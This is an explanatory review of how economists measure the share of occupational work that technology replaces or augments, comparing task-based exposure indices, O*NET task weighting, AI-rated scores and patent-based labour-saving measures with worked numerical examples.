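# Measuring how much of an occupation's work technology replaces, and how the results compare with exposure indices

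## What it means for technology to replace part of an occupation's work

Labour economists have long tried to measure how much of each occupation's work machines and software have taken over from people. This is hard to separate from the work that technology only helps people do. Some researchers rate, task by task, how far a technology could do or speed up an occupation's work, whether or not anyone uses it, and publish the score as an exposure index. Others build direct measures of replacement from patents, workers' reports, income and equipment data, or records of AI use. Both approaches start from the same account of what a job consists of.

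### An occupation as a bundle of tasks

On this account, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as entering invoices or calming a patient. The occupation's task content is all of its tasks together, each weighted by the time it takes or by its importance.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this view to explain how computers had changed the American labour market. They argued that computers substitute for workers in mental or manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and complement workers in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. Reconciling a bank statement follows such rules, but finding out why a good customer has stopped paying mostly doesn't. Their model can explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came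 from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which would not have shown up in counts of workers by occupation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, applied the idea to the whole economy. In their framework, production requires many tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital. This shift, which they call the displacement effect, always lowers labour's share of income. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise that share through what they call the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (above all in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

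A technology can take over a task, help with a task that the worker still does, or create a task that nobody did before. One product often does all three within a single job, so it makes little sense to label whole technologies as "replacing" or "helping".

### Four quantities and two formulas

In the research review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual exposure measures are based on whether automating a task is feasible, and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms automate it.

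The adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation, or of workers who do a given task, who use a technology for that work. Using a nationally representative US survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI. An adoption rate does not measure what the technology does once someone uses it, so a clerk who asks a chatbot to check a letter counts the same as one who lets it write and send the letter.

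Technology replaces part of an occupation's work when it does a task in the worker's place, so that the same output needs less labour. When technology helps with a task the worker still does, it augments the work instead. The replaced share is the share of an occupation's task content that workers used to do and technology now does.

The two main formulas have the same shape:

Exposure = Σ (time share of task × rating of task)

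Replaced share = Σ (time share of task × part of task that technology now does)

Σ means a sum over all the tasks in the occupation. The time shares sum to 1, and both the rating and the part now done range from 0 to 1. A third sum, which uses the part of each task that technology assists, gives the augmented share.

Take an invented clerk with three tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Exposure rating | Part software now does | Part software assists |
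|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Queries | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Exceptions | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exposure is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.575. The replaced share is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the augmented share is 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21. The remaining 0.49 of the work is unchanged. If every clerk in the occupation uses the software every day, the adoption rate is 100%.

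All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The exposure score of 0.575 happens to be close to 0.51, the share of the work that involves the software in any way. An index like this could therefore show accurately where people use a technology but not how much of their work it has replaced.

Whether software augments or replaces work also depends on how finely a researcher divides the tasks. Suppose the software helps the clerk answer queries by looking up the customer's account. This is augmentation if "answer queries" is one task, but replacement of a task if the researcher splits it into "look up the account" and "talk to the customer", even though the clerk does the same work in both cases. Augmentation can also save labour, because a clerk who answers queries faster can answer more of them, so a low replaced share doesn't prove that an employer needs as many hours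 as before.

### Why a replaced share does not give job losses

A replaced share of 0.30 means the loss of 30 clerks in every 100 if the volume of work stays fixed, the remaining tasks take as long as before and the clerks are given no other work. But cheaper processing may bring in more business. If volume rises by 43%, the firm needs 100 clerks again, because 1.43 × 70 is about 100. How strongly demand responds varies from one market to another, and the task data do not measure it.

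How replacement is spread over an occupation's tasks also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that higher average exposure to AI across an occupation's tasks reduces firms' demand for that occupation. They also found that some of this loss is offset when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. They report strong task-level substitution but only modest effects on overall employment, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and wanted more labour, which made up for the reduced demand in exposed occupations.

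It also matters which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that computers heavily automated. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that requires training. Inventory clerks lost many of their more expert tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from about $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to how many people qualify for the remaining work. More people qualify when automation removes the expert tasks, and fewer do when it removes the simple ones. They accept that another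 explanation is plausible for the accounting clerks, namely that rising productivity allowed fewer clerks to meet the demand for their work. Under either explanation, the share of work replaced would not have been enough to predict which occupation would shrink.

The share of work replaced also leaves out new tasks, because it measures only work that people used to do. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Autor and three co-authors, describes new work as creating demand for scarce expertise, which counteracts displacement.

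### Where the lists of tasks come from

Both formulas need a list of tasks and a weight for each. Most researchers take them from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, tasks and working conditions. The Department of Labor launched O*NET in 1998 (National Academies, *A database for a changing economy*), and it now covers more than 900 occupations. Each entry in its *Task Statements* file describes a task in one sentence, marks it as core or supplemental, and includes the number of workers who supplied information and the date of the last update. Many exposure indices start from these statements, including the one in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early assessment of large language models.

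O*NET's occupation codes are based on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US statistical agencies use for employment and wages. Much of the rest of the world uses the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) or a national version of it. To apply American task data abroad, researchers must convert between the two sets of codes. The two systems divide work into occupations differently, so one American occupation may match several international ones or only part of one.

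The task weights are weaker than the task lists because O*NET asks workers how important a task is and how often they do it, and neither answer measures its share of their time. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for AI agents, weights tasks by their average importance on a five-point scale, which it can do for 17,951 of O*NET's 18,797 task statements. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, instead convert the frequency answers for 12,495 tasks into shares that sum to one. These are shares of time only if all tasks within an occupation take equally long.

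The choice can change the results considerably. For example, the clerk might make 70 data entries, answer 25 queries and settle 5 exceptions a day, and clerks might rate the importance of these tasks at 4, 4 and 5.

| Weight | Data entry | Queries | Exceptions | Exposure | Replaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| Frequency | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
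| Importance | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Weighting tasks by frequency gives too much weight to quick, repetitive ones, which software does best. Importance ratings tend to be similar across tasks, so weighting by them understates the differences between tasks. For the same software doing the same tasks, the replaced share ranges from under a quarter to over half, depending on the weights.

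### Tasks that have vanished

Measuring a replaced share also requires a task list from before the technology arrived. Suppose a researcher surveys the clerks only after the software is in place. Out of every 100 hours of the old work, people now do 70: 10 of data entry, 35 of queries and 25 of exceptions. The survey would put data entry at 14% of the clerks' time. Multiplying that by the three quarters of data entry that the software does gives a replaced share of 0.11, when the true figure is 0.30. The exposure score also falls, from 0.575 to 0.39, although the software can do the same tasks as before.

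If the software had taken over all the data entry, the new list would omit that task, and the calculated replaced share would be zero instead of the true 0.40. The error is therefore largest where technology has replaced the most work. Keeping the task list and weights fixed from an early date avoids this error, much as a price index can follow a fixed basket of goods. The sum then excludes work that appears later, such as checking the software's entries, although a description of the present job should include it.

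Early task lists exist, at least for the United States. Autor and Thompson compared the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, with the O*NET of 2018. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so they converted each description into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between every old task and every new one. They then used a cut-off distance to classify tasks as removed, retained or added. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) makes a similar comparison, and its counts illustrate the difficulty. The older source has 114,873 task observations for 12,374 detailed occupations, or about 9 per occupation, while the newer has 20,024 for 974, or about 21 per occupation. One old task may correspond to several new ones, or the reverse.

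Technology has not necessarily replaced a removed task. The task may have moved to another occupation, customers may have stopped wanting it, or an editor may have merged it with another task. The method also misses partial replacement. The clerk in the invented example still does some data entry, so the method would count the task as retained and leave out the 0.30 of the job that software has taken over.

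Current task lists also have gaps. Wang, Haupt and colleagues interviewed 132 workers in six occupations about what they do all day for *TaskNet* (National Bureau of Economic Research, November 2026). The interviews yielded 2,726 reports of tasks, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements that analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description.

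The gap is smaller than those counts suggest. Wang and colleagues checked both lists against interviews they had not used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks those workers reported, and O*NET covered 79%. Many of the 79 additions are probably things that few workers mention. They still matter for measurement, because swapping one list for the other raised some of the exposure estimates for the six occupations and lowered others. TaskNet matched only 75% of O*NET's 118 entries for these occupations. Some of the unmatched entries may be tasks that have disappeared, but with about 22 interviews per occupation, it is just as likely that nobody mentioned them. A fuller list of today's work will be most useful as a baseline for measuring later replacement, but it can't recover tasks that disappeared before the interviews began.

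### Comparing one measure with another

Researchers comparing two measures usually report one of three statistics. A correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1, shows how closely the measures follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A rank correlation, also from -1 to 1, shows how similarly they rank occupations, regardless of the distances between them. Explained variation, or R-squared, is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 means that each measure explains about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variation in the other.

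All three statistics can be perfect even when the levels of exposure and replacement differ. If exposure were exactly twice the replaced share in every occupation, each statistic would equal 1, but the exposure score would overstate the share of work replaced by a factor of two.

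## Rating what technology could do

Researchers build exposure indices to assess whose work a technology could change without waiting for it to spread. Ratings can cover every occupation that has a task list, while records of use cover only people who already use the technology. *GPTs are GPTs* rated 19,265 tasks in 1,016 American occupations within a year of ChatGPT's release, when few people used a language model at work.

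Ratings of what technology could do can identify exposed tasks that records of use miss. For example, the raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, later reported that it had not observed Claude doing this task, but it still thought the rating correct because a language model could in theory speed the task up. Legal constraints, the need for special software and human checks can all delay such a use. A measure built only from records of use would score the task zero, which would describe the present but mislead a college planning courses for future pharmacy technicians.

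Index makers also want one scale for all kinds of work, so that they can compare a web developer with a welder. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), extends the comparison across countries by scoring the tasks in the international classification of occupations. Rating tasks is also cheap. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had a language model score 18,796 task statements in six hours for about $5.

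The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment ten years ahead, has used such scores to pick out the occupations that generative AI seemed most likely to affect. Its economists first used the scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) published in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, and later those from *GPTs are GPTs*. They combined the scores with other research before changing any projection. This is probably the use that suits the scores best, because they only have to be accurate enough to show which occupations to examine further.

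### Whole occupations or individual jobs

The best-known number in this field is 47%, the share of American jobs that Frey and Osborne put at high risk of automation in *The Future of Employment* (2017, first circulated in 2013). They asked machine-learning experts to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. The experts judged each occupation as a whole, and considered both existing technology and what they could foresee over the next couple of decades. Frey and Osborne then used O*NET data to describe how much each occupation required three things they expected to hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They trained a statistical model on these data and the experts' labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk.

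The method produces scores for nearly the whole labour market, but they all depend on just 70 labels from experts. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, it is unclear how accurately the model classifies occupations, and some of its results are surprising, such as the high probabilities for cooks and waiters. Testing the model on labels it had not seen would show only whether its classifications matched the experts' labels, not whether they were correct.

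Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but assessed individual jobs instead of whole occupations. They used a survey of adult skills in which workers report their tasks, estimated how the probabilities varied with those tasks, and then predicted a probability for each worker. With the same cut-off of 0.7, they found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The figure for the United States was also 9%, so the choice of countries doesn't explain why their estimate is lower than Frey and Osborne's.

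Much of it comes from differences between people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation. Yet only about a quarter of these clerks do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact, the kind of social tasks that Frey and Osborne expected to resist automation. A score for the whole occupation hides these differences because it is based on a description of the typical clerk's job.

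The cut-off of 0.7 then magnifies the difference. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a probability of 0.75. If the occupation is scored as a whole, all 100 count as high risk. If the workers' own probabilities are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00, the average is still 0.75, but only 60 workers are above the cut-off. If information about their contact with customers then lowers every probability by 0.15, only 30 are. The average has fallen by 20%, but the number at high risk has fallen by 70% from the original 100. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline figures of 47% and 9% suggest.

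Neither percentage measures the share of work that technology replaces. A probability of 0.8 means that, according to the model, a worker's job is likely to be automatable, not that machines do 80% of the work.

### From abilities to time saved

Felten, Raj and Seamans did not ask anyone which jobs AI could do. They started from the abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the method, AI experts first assessed progress in applications such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Finally the researchers averaged these ratings for each occupation, with more weight on the abilities that matter most there. In simplified form:

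Exposure = Σ (importance of ability × its relatedness to AI) ÷ Σ (importance of ability)

Suppose an occupation needs only oral comprehension, with a relatedness of 0.8, and arm-hand steadiness, with a relatedness of 0.1. If their importance scores are 4 and 1, as they might be for a telephone operator, exposure is (0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.66. If the scores are 1 and 4, as they might be for a barber, exposure is 0.24.

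There are far fewer abilities than tasks, so rating abilities is a quicker way to cover every occupation. But abilities describe the work only indirectly. A receptionist and a judge both need oral comprehension, so progress in speech recognition raises the scores of both. Felten and his co-authors leave open whether AI would replace workers or help them, and other researchers have treated the index as a measure of AI's potential to complement workers. Gmyrek and colleagues note that when Felten and his co-authors updated the index for generative AI in 2023, mostly the same occupations had high scores.

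*GPTs are GPTs* returned to rating tasks, with a more concrete test. Human annotators and GPT-4 each judged whether access to a language model, or to a system built on one, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. Their ratings produce three versions of the index, which differ in how they treat tasks where the time saving depends on extra software.

| Result of the test | Narrow score (α) | Middle score (β) | Broad score (γ) |
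|---|---|---|---|
| Time does not fall by half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A language model alone halves the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra software built on the model is necessary | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a model alone could halve the time that the invented clerk from the previous section spends on queries. Data entry would need extra software to achieve the same saving, and exceptions would still take too long. The middle score is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55.

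On this test, about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. A model alone would speed up about 15% of all tasks, but counting extra software raises that share to between 47 and 56%.

The test concerns hours, which makes it more useful to an economist than relatedness to an ability. It is still crude, because a task that takes 45% less time scores 0, while one that takes half as long scores 1, the same as a task that no longer needs a person at all. If queries and data entry both took half the time, the clerk would save 37.5% of the hours but would still do both tasks.

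The older indices measure exposure to other technology, but together with wages they account for 60 to 72% of the variation in the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. Occupations that score high on exposure to robots or on routine manual work tend to have low exposure to language models, so no single index can measure exposure to automation in general.

### Workers, experts and an AI scorer

For the ILO's 2025 index, Gmyrek and colleagues surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland to get the judgement of people who know the work. They sampled 2,861 tasks from Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753, about ten times as many as the international one. Each person saw 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group and rated, from 0 to 100, how far generative AI could automate each one. After the researchers removed "don't know" answers and people who gave too few ratings, 52,558 ratings remained.

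These raters knew less about the tasks than you would expect from the study's design. The groups were as broad as "professionals", and for 91.5% of the tasks respondents reported nothing similar in their own job. People who used generative AI often gave higher scores than people who did not. They may have known better what it can do, or they may have been enthusiasts.

Labour market experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks. They cut the score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05, because a chatbot can't do the physical work, and raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, were given both scores for each task and proposed a single score. The result matched the experts' score for welding and household budgets. For keeping records of children's classes, where workers had averaged 0.16 and experts 0.43, it was 0.30. The two models'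 proposals correlated at 0.96, but this is weak evidence that the scores are right, because both models were given the same two human scores.

The models used the settled scores as a guide to adjust those in the rest of the survey sample. The researchers then built an AI scorer for new tasks. It predicts each task's score from the 50 highest-scoring examples, the 50 lowest-scoring, and the 30 closest in meaning to the task. They used it to score all 3,265 tasks in the international classification, and checked by hand 364 whose scores had moved by more than a quarter since the ILO's first index in 2023.

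The final step accounts for how much task scores vary within an occupation. Here μ is the mean of those scores and σ is their standard deviation.

| Exposure group | Mean | Condition on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest) | μ at least 0.6 | μ − σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to below 0.6 | μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to below 0.5 | μ + σ at least 0.5 |
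| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4 | μ + σ at least 0.5 |

An occupation with three tasks that each score 0.3 has no spread in its scores and falls outside all four gradients. An occupation with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 has the same mean, but its standard deviation of about 0.36 puts it in Gradient 1. This makes sense, since AI could do most of one of its tasks. The top gradient requires high scores on nearly all tasks, and most of its 13 occupations are clerical.

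By this count, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure and 3.3% are in Gradient 4. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the estimates as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect if everyone fully adopted it. The classification has no information on how important or frequent tasks are, so an hour of data entry every day counts the same as a yearly stocktake.

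### Two official measures from 2026

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, uses the OECD's indicators of what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains and compares them with what each occupation requires. The result is a capability gap. A small gap means that current AI comes close to meeting the occupation's requirements, so low numbers indicate high exposure, the reverse of the other indices. Gaps are smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in work that requires judgement in context, understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

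The measure is meant to look 5 to 10 years ahead, and its makers can update it as AI improves without having every task rated again. It also covers robotics and machine vision, which indices of language models leave out. Two occupations can be equally exposed even if one is exposed to software that writes and reasons and the other to machines that see and move. But closeness to a list of requirements does not show that an AI system could complete a whole task.

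The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), released on 27 August, combines measures developed by others instead of making new ratings. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agency used three estimates of theoretical exposure and two measures based on recorded use of Claude and Microsoft Copilot. It then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another. The very high category has 206 detailed occupations.

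Combining sources makes the result less dependent on the flaws of any one index, but also harder to interpret. An occupation can rank high because AI could do its tasks, because people already use AI for them, or both. The categories are also relative, so "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others.

The agency warns against reading the categories as forecasts of job losses. It expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, though both occupations have very high exposure.

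It also acknowledges that the underlying measures treat tasks as independent of one another. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, gives the example of a repair. AI can suggest the cause of a leak, write the quote and book the visit, but the customer has nothing until somebody reaches the pipe and mends it. Adding up the exposed tasks can therefore exaggerate how much of the service AI could deliver. Even so, Nordqvist reports that the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven indices and found strong agreement that plumbers have minimal exposure, with more disagreement about highly exposed occupations.

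### Replaced or assisted?

Critics' main objection to exposure indices is that most scores do not distinguish replacement from augmentation. For example, a refund that software handles without a clerk can get the same score of 1 as a letter that a clerk writes in half the time with a chatbot.

The makers of the indices mostly accept this. *GPTs are GPTs* defines exposure as a proxy for economic impact, whether the technology augments labour or displaces it. Readers have not always kept to that definition. In a review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues group the index with those that focus on AI's potential to replace workers, while also complaining that exposure has no commonly accepted meaning. Since even specialists can differ over what a score means, a newspaper reader who sees "80% exposed" is unlikely to interpret it correctly.

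The objection applies less to the ILO's scale, where a task scores 1 only if AI could do it without a human operator. But the middle of the scale is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 could mean that AI would do half the task alone, or that it would help a person throughout.

Some researchers have tried to distinguish automation from augmentation by using the spread of scores within an occupation. The ILO's 2023 index labelled occupations with consistently high scores as candidates for automation and those with mixed scores as candidates for augmentation. It called a large group in between "the big unknown". The spread indicates how much of the job would be left for a person, but not what happens within any one task. In 2025, Gmyrek and colleagues replaced the labels with the four gradients.

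### Rating the two separately

A more direct remedy is to ask two questions about each task. Espinal Maya had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate every O*NET task statement from 0 to 100, once for how much generative AI could help as a complementary tool and once for how far it could fully replace the human. He then averaged the first set of ratings within each occupation, weighting tasks by importance, to make an augmentation index, and compared it with earlier indices across 207 occupations.

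The augmentation index correlates 0.85 with the broad score (γ) from *GPTs are GPTs* and 0.79 with the index of Felten and his co-authors. Its correlation with the narrow score (α), which covers tasks that a model can speed up alone, is only 0.21 (0.17 in the paper's abstract). The augmentation ratings therefore share about 72% of their variation with the broad score and about 4% with the narrow one.

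The broad score largely ranks jobs by how much AI could help the people who do them, rather than by risk of replacement.

Espinal Maya also concludes, on thinner evidence, that augmentation and "direct automation" are distinct. He uses "direct automation" for the narrow score, which is based on whether a language model without extra software halves the time a person needs for a task. A lawyer drafting a letter twice as fast with a chatbot would therefore count as direct automation. The low correlation mainly shows that the potential for assistance differs from what a chatbot alone could speed up in 2023.

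His analysis of 11 indices together offers better support. He used principal component analysis, which finds the main independent patterns in a set of measures. The first pattern accounts for 62% of the variation and raises all the indices together, so it seems to represent how relevant AI is to an occupation's work in general. The second accounts for 15% and separates his augmentation index and Felten's from the substitution ratings, with the narrow score on the substitution side. The distinction between helping and replacing therefore appears in the ratings, but it explains only about a quarter as much of the variation as AI's general relevance does.

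These ratings are more trustworthy if other raters give similar ones. A second Claude model, Sonnet 4, rescored 3,666 tasks for augmentation, and its scores correlated 0.76 with Haiku's original scores. GPT-4o-mini, from a different company, scored 114 tasks, and its scores correlated only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. The average score on those 114 tasks ranged from 51 for Haiku to 68 for GPT-4o-mini.

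The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Espinal Maya tried four versions on 329 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 14% of the variation in scores and differences in wording for 22%, although the paper's abstract says that tasks mattered more. One version asked how resistant a task is to AI, which reverses the scale and may inflate the share due to wording. Even so, the ratings are still too imprecise to show what share of an occupation AI would augment and what share it would replace.

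*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) assesses how feasible it would be to train an AI system to do a task by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts the task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Developers build such training to make a system perform a task on its own, so the paper argues that its index is a more direct proxy for automation than most others.

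A language model first decides whether a task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero, as 43.9% of tasks do. Otherwise the model rates the task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as whether anyone can check the result, whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply, and how quickly feedback arrives. With S̄ as the average of the eight ratings, the score is:

Training feasibility = (S̄ − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

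A task rated 7 throughout scores about 67. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero.

The ranking correlates strongly with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, but there are exceptions. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists rank high for exposure to language models but low here, because much of their output is a matter of taste, their setting is hard to simulate or their tasks are physical. Power plant operators and railway conductors rank low for exposure because they handle little text, but high here because much of their work is monitoring and control, for which a simulator can provide both practice and scoring.

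This index comes closer to the idea of replacement because it concerns a system working without a person, but it still rates only what could happen. Even if a system can do a task alone, an employer might use it only to produce first drafts, or the saving in wages might not cover the cost of building the training environment. A zero for stonemasons means only that software can't learn the work in a simulated office, and the index doesn't rate stone-cutting machines.

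### Ratings from 2023 and ratings since

The scores in *GPTs are GPTs* date from 2023. The rubric referred to models like those available through ChatGPT at the time of labelling, which came from the GPT-3.5 family, although GPT-4's abilities also influenced the authors. They assessed models that handled text and code, and treated most other abilities as additions. The ratings are still used. Anthropic's observed exposure measure, for example, uses them to identify tasks that a language model could in theory speed up.

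The ILO has revised its 2023 ratings, raising some scores and lowering others. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations because models could now work with images, sound and video and had begun to carry out tasks with several steps. Clerical scores fell. Tasks such as taking minutes and scheduling appointments had scored as high as 0.9 in 2023, but Gmyrek and colleagues came to see this as too optimistic after two years in which people tried the tools and found that much of the work still needed a person. The average across occupations barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. A change in an index over time therefore reflects what raters have learned about the work as well as advances in the technology.

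Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that Yin and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the 2023 rubric to O*NET's current tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on which model did the rating.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink got much steadier results with models from 2026. Occupation scores from their main rater, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correlated 0.97 with those from both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The yes-or-no question about physical work is probably part of the reason. The models agreed on it for about 94% of tasks, and it alone gives a large part of the labour market a score at or near zero. The eight narrow questions may also help, because they leave less room for interpretation than a single question about time saved.

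## Reading labour-saving intent from patents

Exposure indices depend on somebody's judgement of what a technology could do, whereas patents offer evidence from the people who design it. Applicants have to explain what their machine does, and some add that it will let its owner employ fewer people. *Labour-saving automation* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2023) used such applications to build a direct measure of how exposed each American occupation is to labour-saving robots.

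One objection to expert ratings is that they are subjective and can change. The other common approach is to count the robots in each industry. *Labour saving automation and occupational exposure*, a set of slides from 2023, argues that such indirect measures can mix up the effect of a technology with other features of firms and industries, and can lump very different machines together. A patent describes a particular machine, so a researcher can compare the machine's functions with the tasks of a particular job.

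Patents can reveal labour-saving intent only if inventors care about saving labour and write about it. Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robots and the origin of their labour saving impact* that the search for ways to use less labour has guided invention throughout the history of capitalism. They quote Karl Marx on the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that put rebellious English spinners out of work.

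### Finding the patents

The search began with all 3,557,435 applications that the US Patent and Trademark Office published between 2009 and 2018. The researchers counted an application as robotic if it carried one of 174 official classification codes for robots, which gave 10,929. They also included any application that used the word "robot" or a variant at least ten times, which added 18,860. The minimum of ten excludes inventions that robots are only used to test, such as golf balls. The total was 29,789, or 0.84% of all applications.

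They then looked for sentences that contained a word from each of three lists, in any grammatical form.

| Verb | Object | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| reduce, replace, eliminate, save, lower, substitute, automate | labour, worker, human, employee, manpower, job | cost, expenditure, expense, hour, intensity, task, time, skill |

The lists allow 7 × 6 × 8 = 336 combinations, such as "reduce", "labour" and "cost". The search flagged 1,666 applications. The researchers checked them all by hand and kept 1,276, which is 77% of those flagged and 4.3% of the robotic applications.

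Checking by hand removes false positives but can't recover patents that the search missed. An inventor applying to patent a welding robot might mention only neater welds, even though the robot does a welder's work. Montobbio and colleagues accept that their cautious search leads to underestimates. A uniform underestimate wouldn't change the ranking of occupations, but inventors may mention labour savings more readily in warehousing, where wages are a large cost, than in surgery, where buyers care more about precision. The measure would then rank warehouse work too high relative to surgery.

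The wording could also reflect the habits of a few patent attorneys. Montobbio and colleagues checked this and found that more than 450 firms or people had represented the applicants, with the busiest handling only 37 applications. A harder problem is that some of the sentences are generic. In one of the two examples the paper prints, the applicant writes that many industries use automated systems to "reduce labo[u]r costs and/or increase productivity". This shows that the applicant sees labour saving as a selling point, but reveals little about whose work the invention would replace.

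### From technology classes to tasks

To find out whose labour the patents aim to save, the researchers used the Cooperative Patent Classification, which gives each type of technology a code and an official definition. They compared the definitions of 671 broad classes with 19,231 task descriptions from O*NET, making nearly 13 million pairs. They used the definitions rather than the patents' own texts because most of a patent's text is unrelated to what people do at work.

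The comparison uses cosine similarity, a measure of how far two texts use the same words. A program reduces words to their roots, so that "loading" becomes "load", and drops common ones such as "the". It then represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each word in a shared dictionary. For two texts with word values x and y:

Cosine similarity = Σ (x × y) ÷ (√Σx² × √Σy²)

The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose a class is defined as "loading and stacking boxes", and each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

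| Task | Words that count | Words shared with the class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load boxes onto trucks | load, box, truck | 2 | 2 ÷ (√3 × √3) = 0.67 |
| Repair machines that load boxes | repair, machine, load, box | 2 | 2 ÷ (√3 × √4) = 0.58 |
| Stow cargo | stow, cargo | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly gives a high score to the person who loads trucks. It scores the mechanic almost as high, even though a new loading machine would probably mean more work for mechanics. The docker who stows cargo does much the same job as the loader but scores zero, because the docker's task description uses different words.

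The real calculation gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain it, so a word found in one text in 100 counts nearly three times as much as a word found in one in five. Montobbio and colleagues illustrate the results with the class for preparing coffee and tea. Its similarity is about 0.81 to the task of preparing and serving drinks and about 0.01 to operating metalworking machines. The 0.01 comes entirely from the root "mill", which coffee mills share with milling machines.

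Each task's score is then a sum over all the classes:

Task score = Σ (frequency of class in labour-saving patents × similarity of class to task)

These frequencies only partly separate labour-saving technology from technology that complements workers, though Montobbio and colleagues regard them as the step that does so. A class that is common in every kind of robot patent, such as one for gripping objects, will also be common in the labour-saving ones, and the formula doesn't correct for that. A high score may therefore show that a task resembles what robots do in general.

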